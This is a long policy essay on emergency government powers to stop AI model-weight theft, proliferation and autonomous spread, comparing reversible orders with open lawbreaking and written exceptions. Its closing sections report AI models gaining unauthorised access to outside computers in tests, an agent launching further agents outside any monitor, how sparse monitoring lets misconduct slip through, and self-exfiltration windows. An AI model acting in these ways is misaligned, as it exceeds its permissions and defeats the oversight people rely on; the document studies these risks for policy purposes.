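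In reply to the problem of enormous losses, Sunstein points out that irreplaceable things are not infinitely valuable, since people trade unique things for ordinary ones all the time. He also favours extra precautions against catastrophes, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of such losses, but warns that eliminating a worst case sometimes does more harm than good.

Vermeule replies that precautions can have extreme outcomes too. He makes the point against people who would limit government power for fear of dictatorship, but it applies equally to officials who fear an AI disaster. A power to destroy any company's models and machines at an hour's notice might help someone seize control of a country. *K* can then be enormous too, so the size of *L* is no longer enough to decide the question.

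These replies stop an official from winning the argument just by naming a catastrophe. They also make the rule harder to use, because if both *L* and *K* include remote disasters that nobody can measure, small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer. An official who already wants to give the order could easily find numbers that support it.

### The cost of abuse

*K* covers what the order destroys, but not the harm done by officials who use the power dishonestly, for instance by exaggerating *p* to ruin a company they dislike. Posner and Vermeule define a well-functioning government as one that makes no systematic errors, aims at everyone's welfare, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to restrict it during one. This definition assumes that most of what defenders of the limit worry about will not happen. In *Foolish Deference*, a review of their book, Huq (2007)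 objected that the Bush administration's claims to special competence conflicted with mounting evidence of negligence and malfeasance.

Vermeule accepts that officials will abuse emergency powers, but argues that a country should aim for the best level of official abuse, which is above zero, because a government too weak to abuse its powers would also be too weak to prevent other harms. Courts accept some convictions of innocent people on similar grounds, because a legal system that never convicted an innocent person would have to let almost every guilty one go. Vermeule (2008) adds that the growth of executive power in an emergency proves little unless the executive gets more power than rational legislators would give it.

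The cost of abuse should count more in the legislature's decision whether to grant the power than in the official's decision whether to use it. Suppose one emergency in ten resembles the row with the weak step and the 15-day court, and officials rightly wait in the other nine. A power to act irreversibly then saves about 81 in that one emergency, or about 8 per emergency on average. If abuse of the power costs more than this average, the legislature should not grant it, even though an honest official would sometimes use it well. The rate at which officials misuse irreversible powers is therefore as important as how well such powers work.

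The legislature also has to consider whether the power would last. According to a "ratchet" theory, governments expand their powers in a crisis and never fully give them back. Posner and Vermeule found no evidence of this in the history of American security policy, and complained that the theory's supporters rarely explain what would keep the powers in place. But a permanent order has lasting effects even without a ratchet, because the company's model is gone even if the power expires the next day.

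*A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, is highly sceptical that more flexible rules would manage the dangers of government better. It notes that Vermeule repeatedly raises the possibility that limits on presidential power might provoke abuses, though he concedes this possibility is remote. Someone who wants to drop the limit to reversible actions needs stronger evidence than a remote possibility.

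Vermeule's position is compatible with a fixed limit. He insists that whoever writes the rules should consider the risks on both sides, but says this leaves open which institution should weigh them in a particular case. A legislature could compare the harms of theft, delay, honest mistakes and abuse, and conclude that officials with an hour to decide should not make such comparisons at all. Or it could conclude that they should take a permanent step in a few situations it has described in advance.

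## Two ways to make exceptions: breaking the law openly or writing them in advance

A legislature may normally allow only reversible actions but worry that this limit would be a mistake in a rare emergency. It can describe such emergencies in the statute and permit an irreversible step in them, or it can keep the statute strict and rely on an official to break it, say so publicly, and accept the consequences.

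### Act, disclose, be judged

After the attacks of September 2001, the legal scholar Gross (2003) argued in *Chaos and Rules* that the law should stay strict and that officials should openly break it in extreme cases. He argues that grave emergencies call for extraordinary measures, that constitutions have done little to stop governments from taking them, and that these measures tend to stay in the law after the crisis ends. A frightened government will therefore break a strict rule, or stretch a flexible one until the stretching becomes normal.

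In Gross's main example, the police are holding someone who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall, and they are certain that only torture will reveal where it is. Gross expects them to use torture whether or not it is legal, and then to deny it or argue that it was legal. He would prefer that the law continue to forbid torture without exception and that the police admit they broke it. He grants that every part of the example can be disputed, including how the police could be so certain.

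In the case of the rented server, the official would order the investigators to wipe the disks, knowing that the law forbids it. Afterwards the official would publish what happened and why, and admit that it was illegal. The public then decides how to respond. The legislature can pass an act of indemnity, a statute that frees people from liability for something that was illegal when they did it. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, a jury can refuse to convict, and voters can re-elect a minister who has confessed. If nobody forgives the official, they may be dismissed, sued for damages or tried for a crime. Even if the public forgives the official, the customers who lost their files may still get compensation.

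Gross distinguishes what the official should do from whether any available choice avoids serious wrongdoing, two questions that people often merge. An official could be right to wipe the disks and still wrong the customers. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought a ruler could act against the law for the public good, and that the people had in effect agreed to this beforehand. Gross instead wants their agreement to be explicit, to concern one particular act, and to come afterwards.

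An American naval case has most of these steps. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships leaving them as well. Captain George Little helped to capture a Danish ship sailing from the French colony of Saint-Domingue to the Danish island of St. Thomas. In 1804 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a president could not authorise what Congress had not, and Little had to pay damages although nobody doubted his motives. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. Little was following orders, so he is an imperfect model for someone who breaks the law knowingly. General Andrew Jackson fits better. In New Orleans in 1815 he defied a court order concerning a prisoner and jailed the judge. He paid a $1,000 fine himself, and Congress repaid him 29 years later.

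The classic statement of the idea is *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, a letter Jefferson wrote in 1810, the year after he left the presidency. In it, he considers whether officers in high positions sometimes have a duty to go beyond the law. He imagines that in 1805 Spain had offered to sell the Floridas for a reasonable sum, three weeks before Congress was due to meet and could approve the money. Jefferson says the president should wait if the offer would probably still be open when Congress voted. But if an obstructive congressman could delay the vote until spring, and Spain would have changed its mind by then, the president should buy the land and trust the country to forgive him. Jefferson is comparing how long the opportunity will last with how long authorization will take, as the official must with the server.

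Jefferson also limits who may break the law. People with "petty duties" should obey even an imperfect law, because their lawbreaking would do more harm than the law's faults. Only people who have accepted great responsibilities should take the risk, and only on great occasions. A cabinet minister meets that description more easily than a night duty officer.

### The price of uncertain forgiveness

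Gross wants officials to be unsure of forgiveness, because the doubt makes lawbreaking costly without making it impossible. Suppose an official expects a personal penalty *C* if the public does not forgive the act, and puts the chance of forgiveness at *q*. The expected price of breaking the law is then

(1 − *q*)*C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 100. If the public forgives nine in ten justified acts but only two in ten unjustified ones, the expected penalty is 10 for a justified wipe and 80 for an unjustified one, which is roughly what a legislature would want. If the public forgives nine in ten of both, the expected penalty is 10 either way, and uncertainty about forgiveness deters hardly anyone. If it forgives two in ten of both, the expected penalty is always 80, and an official who would be right to wipe the disks may still not do it. So the scheme depends less on how uncertain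 forgiveness is than on whether it goes to the officials who deserve it.

Gross cites the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who suggests that American society punishes officials mildly, if at all, for breaking the law when the act turns out to have been justified. If it turns out to have been unjustified, Schauer suggests, they suffer more than they would for an equally bad policy that was legal.

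However, people judge decisions with hindsight. In the earlier worked case where the reversible step was weak and the court took 15 days, the official was right to act even though the alarm had only a one-in-five chance of being real. Four out of five officials who made that correct decision would later learn that they had destroyed strangers' files because of a forgotten backup. If the public forgives only the officials whose alarms were real, an official who decides correctly has an 80% chance of being punished.

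Jefferson saw this problem in the case of General James Wilkinson, who had arrested suspected conspirators in New Orleans and sent them away for trial, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory. Wilkinson was expecting an attack by a British fleet that did not exist. Jefferson insisted that citizens judge him by the information he had then, whether or not it was correct. Gross's scheme needs voters to show the same restraint, but nobody can force them to. The official with the server may also struggle to show what they knew at the time, since wiping it could destroy the best evidence of a theft.

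### Too timid or too bold

Many officials would not risk breaking the law, since doing nothing breaks no rule. Gross replies that officials can overcome doubt about being forgiven when the stakes are high enough. That is plausible for a president, who may expect to be judged well later, but much less so for a civil servant who could lose a career by acting and would lose nothing by waiting.

Bolder officials may count on a pardon. The English jurist Dicey gives a British example in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*. Between 1794 and 1801, Parliament repeatedly suspended the right of people held on suspicion of treason to demand a trial or release. Unlawful arrests remained unlawful, but ministers and their agents expected Parliament to protect them afterwards, and in 1801 it passed an act of indemnity reaching back to 1793. Dicey says that suspension combined with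 the prospect of indemnity gave the government arbitrary powers.

Even so, Dicey thought that in times of tumult or invasion ministers "must break the law and trust for protection to an Act of Indemnity." He thought the danger was limited because Parliament might refuse to pass the act if the public suspected gross abuse, and because an act protected only the conduct its wording covered. The 1801 act, for example, covered arrests and detention but would not have protected anyone who executed a political prisoner. Once an act was in force, though, judges would not reconsider it. *Responsible government in the Dominions* quotes a 1907 ruling in which the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, said it could not discuss the wisdom of an indemnity passed in Natal.

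Modern American practice is more forgiving. When Gross wrote, victims could sue federal officials personally for violating constitutional rights, but the government almost always reimbursed the officials. The Supreme Court has since made such suits much harder to bring. Gross regards automatic reimbursement as a flaw in how the system works, not in the idea behind it. He adds that officials are uneasy about breaking the law, and that having to give reasons in public restrains them even when they expect forgiveness.

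This restraint works only on officials who intend to confess. Jefferson believed his purchase of Louisiana in 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but he admitted it in a private letter. An official who wipes a server during a classified operation would find it even easier to justify keeping quiet.

Official lawbreaking may also spread. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that a government that breaks the law "breeds contempt for law." Gross answers that an official who confesses to breaking a rule acknowledges its authority, while one who stretches it teaches people that anything can be made legal. He draws on Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson wrote that a military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, but a judgment approving it "lies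 about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. That risk is a good reason to hesitate before writing any exception into a statute.

Gross's approach would help a company less if it received an unlawful order. Dicey explains that under English law a superior's orders don't excuse an illegal act, and American law treated Captain Little much the same way. A hosting company that wiped its customers' disks on an official's word could face lawsuits from all of them. Its lawyers would know from the statute that the order was invalid, and might spend the whole hour arguing about it. Companies might comply anyway, as most Danish mink farmers did in 2020 with a cull order that had no legal basis, but an official could not rely on that. The investigators can wipe the rented server themselves, but they would probably need a developer's engineers to delete a model from the developer's data centre.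 A later indemnity could cover these helpers too, but it would come too late to reassure them.

### Deciding before the emergency

People who would write the exceptions in advance think an emergency is the worst time to work out what is allowed. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) begins with two nurses preparing a blood transfusion for Holmes's daughter, who was in a coma after a fall. One nurse read out the blood type on the bag while the other read out the name and blood type on the chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They knew delay was dangerous, but they took the time because the wrong blood could have killed her.

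Holmes was answering supporters of the Bush administration who said that a president fighting terrorism had to be free of inherited legal rules. He points out that in an emergency room, urgency is the main reason to follow rules. People under pressure freeze, panic or fix on one danger and miss another, and they are slow to admit mistakes. A rehearsed routine reduces these errors. It also saves time, because nobody has to decide what to do next or who should do it.

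Holmes argues that people will make familiar mistakes even when responding to a new kind of threat, which, unlike a transfusion, may not resemble anything in the manual. He accepts that some rules would get in the way if people followed them slavishly. In one of his examples, a five-step checklist that included washing hands and wearing sterile gowns cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. A federal office then prohibited the checklist because it conflicted with rules about patients' consent to research.

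Elaine Scarry, a social theorist at Harvard, reached a similar view in her book *Thinking in an Emergency*. In an interview quoted in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011), she says that governments often claim, spuriously, that the need for speed leaves no time for deliberation. She finds that thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible." Her book's examples include cardiopulmonary resuscitation. People do the thinking during training, long before they meet someone whose heart has stopped, so they can then act at once.

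Neither writer shows that a statute should permit irreversible steps. A well-rehearsed protocol could just as easily forbid officials to wipe a disk. The research institute Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers for AI crises in advance, with predefined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. But the powers it describes include requests for data and temporary restrictions on operations, which the reversible-only limit would already allow.

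The case for including permanent steps in a written exception rests on the weaknesses of Gross's scheme. A written exception protects officials who follow it, so even a cautious official can do the right thing without risking prison. It can also require a company to cooperate and protect the company from lawsuits for doing so. And it lets legislators decide which losses are worth accepting before anyone knows whose files are on the server.

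Gross would reply that exceptions rarely stay narrow. Israeli governments used emergency orders to send strikers back to work when nothing was urgent or when milder measures were available. One study found that the ease of issuing these orders had a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could avoid negotiating. In Ireland, the police stretched laws passed against terrorism, and the courts and the public accepted this. The police then began using the laws against ordinary criminals, and the legislature finally wrote them into the general criminal law. An exception that covers only a specific act, such as deleting stolen weights, would be harder to stretch than a general emergency power, but officials could still exaggerate the evidence that the weights had been stolen.

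### Spoiled poultry and deleted malware

American law already lets officials destroy some kinds of property before the owner gets a hearing. In 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten and planned to destroy. A city ordinance gave them this power. The company refused and went to court, arguing that the owner should be heard first.

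The Supreme Court ruled for the city in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). The owner could get a hearing afterwards by suing the people who destroyed the food. In that lawsuit, the inspectors could not rely on their own finding and would have to convince a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat. The ordinance gave inspectors permission in advance, but they still had to answer for their mistakes, much as Gross wants officials to do.

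The company also argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for another three months in cold storage. The Court replied that legislators could decide whether to require a hearing beforehand. So it allowed a permanent step even where a reversible one, such as sealing the barrels in the warehouse, might have worked. The objection to the reversible-only limit is narrower, since it concerns emergencies in which reversible steps fail. Poultry is also easy to pay for afterwards, unlike a customer's only copy of a file.

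Two operations against malware are closer to the server case. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return to a server. Many owners removed the programs, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them weeks later. In April a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to connect to those servers through the web shells, copy the shells as evidence and delete them. The FBI did not fix the underlying flaws or look for other malware. It did not ask the owners first, but tried to notify them afterwards by email, or through their internet providers if it had no address.

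The other operation was larger. On 14 January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department said that hackers working for the Chinese government had installed it. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found a way to send infected machines a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it did not disrupt the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Owners received notice through their internet providers.

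Both operations relied on an exception created in 2016, when a change to the federal rules of criminal procedure let a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more court districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. The judge hears only from the government, so approval need not be slow, but investigators still cannot act alone. In that respect, the procedure resembles the on-call panel that defenders of the limit might accept.

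These warrants show that American courts will let the government delete files from people's computers without asking them, but not that this can happen within an hour. The Texas court acted more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and the PlugX operation took months. The deletions also did the owners almost no harm, because the FBI removed only malware.

A similar order for the rented server would remove only the suspicious file. The other customers would keep their data, and if the file turned out to be a backup, the developer would probably still have the original. A mistake would then do far less harm than wiping the disks would. But investigators would have to find every piece of the file, and a thief who had encrypted it or split it up could make that impossible in the time available.

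### Acts that no statute may authorise

Careful drafting cannot make every irreversible act lawful. In January 2003, an armed man stole a motor glider and circled over Frankfurt, threatening to crash it into the European Central Bank. He landed safely, but Germany later passed an Aviation Security Act, which took effect in 2005. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, but only if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack.

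On 15 February 2006, the German Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down, partly because of the limits on using the armed forces inside Germany. The court also held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects to save others. It rejected the argument that they were going to die anyway. It also noted that people on the ground could rarely be sure what was happening on board and would have only minutes to decide. The dignity objection did not apply if the aircraft was unmanned or carried only the attackers.

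The German court's ruling was about killing passengers, so it gives no reason to forbid a statute that allows officials to wipe a server. It matters more for orders that would knowingly kill bystanders, such as an order to cut the power to a region's hospitals. Engineers could switch that power back on, so the court's boundary differs from the one between reversible and irreversible steps, and a legislature may need both.

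The court left open how criminal law would treat a minister who gave the order anyway. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give it in an extreme case. The head of an association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. Jung's announcement resembled Gross's scheme, except that Gross wants officials to confess to a particular act after they have done it. A minister who promises to break the law is closer to announcing a new policy, and the pilots had time to decide not to carry it out.

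### The official's choice at midnight

Under a strict statute, the official with the rented server has to judge whether wiping the disks is necessary, and then whether to risk their career by acting on that judgement. If so, they need to find someone willing to do it. They would also be wise to spend a few minutes writing down the evidence and their reasons, because that record may later be their only defence.

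Under a written exception, the official has to decide whether the facts meet the statute's conditions. This takes less courage than breaking the law openly, but more discipline. An official who badly wants to act may treat an ambiguous file transfer as a confirmed theft, and one who is afraid of being wrong may keep asking for more proof until it is too late. Having a second person check the facts independently, like the nurse with the chart, could help prevent a hasty decision but might make delay worse.

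Legislators will also fail to foresee some emergencies. If the server holds something the exception does not cover, the strict rule still applies, and the official can either leave the disks alone or wipe them illegally and admit it in the morning.

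## Whether reversible steps can stop theft, proliferation or spread in time

An exception to the reversible-only limit, whether a statute contains it or an official makes it illegally, is useful only in emergencies where reversible steps fail. Defenders of the limit expect such emergencies to be very rare, while people who would weigh each case or write exceptions in advance expect enough of them to be worth planning for. Much of this disagreement is about the engineering questions of how long a file takes to copy, how soon somebody notices, and whose machine receives the copy.

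A harm is beyond recall once the developer can no longer end it by acting on machines it controls. Before then, cutting the network connection or shutting the machines down will usually work if somebody orders it soon enough. Afterwards, officials have to act on other people's machines.

### The time needed to copy a model

A thief has to get into the developer's network, reach the machines that hold the weights, send the file out and keep the copy somewhere safe. The theft can't be undone once the last part of the file arrives. An incomplete copy is probably not much use, although a thief with enough chips might be able to repair one that is nearly complete.

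If the file is *S* terabytes and the link carries *R* gigabits per second, the transfer takes

*t* = 8,000 × *S* / *R* seconds,

because a terabyte is 8,000 gigabits. The table applies this to a file of two terabytes. That size is illustrative. It is twice Barnett's figure for the top openly available models, and developers rarely publish the size of their closed ones.

| Speed of the link | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied after 30 minutes | Share copied after 90 minutes |
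|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 11% | 34% |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Let *a* be the time between the start of the copying and the moment somebody notices, and *b* the time from then until somebody cuts the link. Cutting the link prevents the theft if

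*a* + *b* < *t*.

If a developer noticed the transfer at once but spent half an hour ruling out a false alarm, it would lose only a ninth of the file at 1 gigabit per second, but all of it at 10 gigabits per second.

In practice *a* may be much longer than *b*. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access path had been open for several weeks. The contractors could only use the models, and nobody took any weights. A thief with access to the weights for that long could probably have copied them, even at 10 megabits per second.

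### Limits on outgoing data

Developers can make *t* longer by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind. A model's weights are a very large file, so a low cap makes them slow to steal. Meanwhile, security systems can spot the unusual traffic and block it, which is a reversible step that needs no order from an official. Anthropic expected the caps eventually to be low enough that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed.

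But the cap can't be lower than the developer's legitimate traffic. A service that sends its customers one terabyte of text a day averages about 93 megabits per second, so its developer could not set the cap much below 100. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 44 hours and would cut off every customer, which somebody would surely notice. Using a tenth of it would take 18.5 days, but the extra traffic might look like an ordinary change in demand. A thief can also shrink the file before sending it by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size would cut every time in the table by three quarters.

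So a cap slows a theft, and the developer's monitoring has to detect it in the extra time. Anthropic also required any employee who needed access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. That approval expires automatically. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's later disclosures, counts ten such controls, including the caps. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not reveal which six.

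These defences are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic's stated scope excludes sophisticated insiders and government hackers who use newly discovered flaws, and the company says no frontier developer can reliably stop them. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported security reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 should keep out criminals, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state-backed attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) includes Anthropic's objection that RAND assessed it without access to its internal systems. Even so, Anthropic's stated scope suggests much the same level.

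Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that this could slow the development of new models.

Outsiders without a government behind them can also break into AI companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. A break-in is the first stage of stealing a model's weights, though it doesn't necessarily reach them.

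Stopping a theft may also mean cutting many network links. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic ships its weights to many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An official who suspected a theft would need to know which data centre the weights were leaving, or be willing to disconnect all of them.

The commentary on Anthropic's report also gives reasons to expect more attempts to steal model weights. Developers keep adding computers from suppliers with uneven security. They are also checking customers' identities more strictly and making their models harder to imitate, which makes theft relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

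An automatic network cut is therefore probably enough against ordinary criminals, but nobody outside the companies has shown that *a* + *b* is less than *t* when the attacker is a capable government.

### Copies that officials can reach but not hold

Once the thief has the whole file, the developer achieves nothing by cutting its link or deleting its own weights, and only action against the thief's copy can help.

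If the stolen copy is in a data centre whose operator cooperates, the operator can disconnect the machine and lock it in a cage. That stops the thief immediately, as effectively as wiping the machine would, and a court can order the deletion later. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service with the copy on its own machines, officials will usually not know where it is. A government might break in and delete it, but the operation would fail if it missed a single backup. The thief could make that backup in under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second.

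A permanent step is therefore most useful when officials can send commands to a machine but can't keep control of it. The rented server is one example. The thousands of computers in the FBI's malware operations were another, since agents couldn't realistically have guarded each one.

Even then, investigators may have a reversible alternative to wiping the files. They could encrypt them in place and give the key to a court. The renter could then send only encrypted data abroad, and the other customers would get their files back when the court released the key. Ransomware criminals already encrypt files on other people's machines, so the method works.

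It is less clear whether encryption would be quick enough. Encrypting two terabytes within the hour means processing about 560 megabytes every second, which fast solid-state drives can do but ordinary hard disks cannot. Overwriting the same disks would take about as long, though many drives have a built-in erase command that finishes far sooner. Investigators could save time by encrypting the suspicious file first. But if the renter interrupted them halfway, some customers might still lose files permanently, even though encryption is reversible in principle.

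### Why takedowns fail

Proliferation often starts among a few people who know each other, before strangers can download the file. Before publication, the developer or a court can take the reversible step of holding back the release. If someone has already leaked the file, officials can order websites to take it offline, suspend the accounts that share it, and require known holders to hand over their computers for safekeeping, all of which can also be reversed.

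They work badly once many people have mirrored the file, meaning that they have put up copies of their own. Suppose officials can find and remove any one copy with probability *q*, and that success with one copy doesn't affect the others. The chance of removing all *n* copies is

*q*^*n*.

If *q*, the chance of removing any one copy, is 99%, officials have a 90% chance of removing all of 10 copies, a 37% chance with 100 and less than a 1% chance with 500. The real odds are probably worse. Anyone who still has the file can make new copies during the search. Some holders will keep theirs on offline drives or live in countries that ignore the order. Many file-sharing networks also pass pieces of a file directly between users, so there is no central website to close.

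Permanent steps fail for the same reason. Deleting 499 copies is no better than blocking them if the last one survives. Barnett and colleagues suggest defences that developers would have to build in before any leak, such as making a model that runs only on particular hardware or one that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. They rate both as low in readiness, which on their scale means not even working prototypes exist.

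A permanent step is most likely to work early, when officials know of perhaps five people who have the file. Officials could delete it from all five computers, but seizing the computers would also stop the owners from sharing the file, and would preserve evidence of whether they already had. Deletion is better only if officials can't seize the computers. Neither step can prove that nobody passed the file on.

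Distillation of the kind Townsend reported can spread a model's abilities through its answers alone. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's threshold for a successful distillation attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts, plus a real improvement in the rival model's performance at high-risk tasks. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes, they would total one gigabyte, far too little for a cap on outgoing data to catch.

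The developer can close suspicious accounts or show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic shows summaries but describes its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. Once a rival has the transcripts, pausing or deleting the original model will not remove what the rival's model has learned.

### How long a leak matters

A leaked model gives people new abilities only until they could have got the same abilities legally. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Researchers also say that China's embrace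 of open models is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

Suppose a leak causes extra harm at a steady rate for *G* months, until an open model catches up. If officials delay use of the leaked copy by *d* months, they prevent *d*/*G* of that harm. A one-month delay prevents a third of the harm if the open model catches up in three months, but only about 15% if it takes six and a half months.

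A short gap before the next open model favours the reversible-only limit. Temporary steps prevent a larger share of the harm, and a permanent step has less left to prevent, because even a perfect deletion gains only the months until that model's release. In the decision rule for comparing two orders, a short gap lowers *L*, the loss if nobody acts.

However, the three-month figure is probably too low for the models that matter most. It compares open models with closed ones that the public can use, but the leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, which a thief with a choice would take instead. A general score may also hide a larger gap in one dangerous ability, as it does in cybersecurity.

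Three months can also be long enough to do permanent damage. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack a hospital network, the harm isn't undone when open models later become capable of the same attack. If the thief uses the model to speed up its own AI research, it may keep its lead even after open models have caught up with the stolen version.

A government that steals a model is unlikely to publish it. In its position on open models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services. The same could be true of a stolen model, and officials might never learn that it was in use. The gap is therefore a good reason not to take drastic steps when an ordinary commercial model leaks, but a much weaker one when the model is unreleased and has an ability that no open model has.

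### Evidence that AI systems can spread

To spread, an AI system has to leave the environment where its developer put it, get a copy running elsewhere, and then add copies faster than people remove them. It is past recall once the first outside copy is running, though officials may still find that copy easily.

Tests show that models can do parts of this. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an evidence review by the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that AI systems can copy their weights to external servers, but it also says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The institute defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent or undo what the system does, which is much more than making one copy in a laboratory.

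More recent incidents happened on real networks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one test challenge 122 times with the models' usual safeguards switched off and internet access allowed. By the blogger's account, ten runs led to 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

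All of these incidents involved unauthorised access or attempted attacks, not lasting copies of a model. They make the early stages of autonomous spread more believable, but are weak evidence of whether a system could get its own weights out, pay for the chips to run them and evade a search. Somani and colleagues also warn that a model may behave differently in a test than in use, so neither a good nor a bad result settles the question.

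Developers may not notice the early stages. In one incident at Anthropic, an AI agent working on a sensitive group of computers started further agents that no automatic monitor covered. Staff found out only because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. According to the same commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in a category of traffic where its monitor checked 0.2% of exchanges. If a monitor picks exchanges at random at that rate and flags every bad one it checks, it takes about 350 bad exchanges to have an even chance of catching at least one.

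### Keeping up with a spreading system

How quickly a system copies itself matters more than how many copies exist. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of copies doubles every six hours. One copy becomes 16 after a day and 256 after two. If officials then remove 90% of them, about 26 remain, and there are 256 again about 20 hours later. Removing 99% delays the return to 256 by about 40 hours. To gain more than a few days, officials would have to find every copy or stop new ones from being made.

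Real growth would probably be slower, because each copy of a frontier model needs several specialised chips. This also gives officials a good reversible option, because they can ask cloud companies to suspend the accounts renting the chips, and the companies can restore any honest customer's account afterwards. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and job platforms, so that a system would have trouble getting machines and money. They also suggest tracing a system through its internet addresses.

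Wiping a machine has no advantage over suspending its account if the company will keep the account suspended. As with theft, the hard cases are machines that officials can reach only briefly and those that nobody has found.

### When regaining control is costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the worst incidents into those where people could regain control at an extremely high cost and those where they could not regain it at all. He sees no point in planning a response to the second kind, because by definition no response would work. An emergency power to destroy things would therefore be useless in those cases. Governments should prepare so that fewer incidents become impossible to control, for instance by giving people physical switches that quickly shut down energy infrastructure.

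In the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from incidents in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for anyone to follow. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that disconnect systems automatically and that people can quickly reset. They work like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. These breakers are reversible steps set up in advance, as defenders of the limit want. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

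An adversarial system needs stronger measures because it may adapt. Gruetzemacher would start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular machines, then cut networks and close data centres. In the most extreme case, governments would shut down power and production, although this would probably disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. Each measure should stay in place until someone verifies that the system is no longer a threat.

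Gruetzemacher describes an early "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet built up spare copies. This is probably when action would work best and when the case for authority to act quickly against autonomous spread is strongest. The window may be short, since he expects few incidents to involve only two or three data centres. He thinks a problem that has spread beyond one building is likely to be much larger.

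Within that window, officials could often use reversible steps, as long as whoever runs the machines cooperates. A permanent step would help if an unwilling or unreachable host owned some of the machines. Officials would still have to find every copy in time, because deleting all but one would only delay the spread.

Even a successful shutdown may not end the emergency. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system, so that it can no longer act freely, from neutralising it, so that it will not return. If people reconnect the networks too soon, a dormant copy could start running and the emergency would begin again. Neutralising the system may require permanent steps, such as deleting every copy or replacing the computers.

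This second stage usually doesn't require authority to act quickly, because a court can decide what to delete while the machines are off. That doesn't work if containment leaks, or if it does so much harm that nobody can keep it going until the court rules. An internet shutdown may be reversible, but if it is cutting off medical supplies, few governments could maintain it for two weeks while waiting for a judgment.

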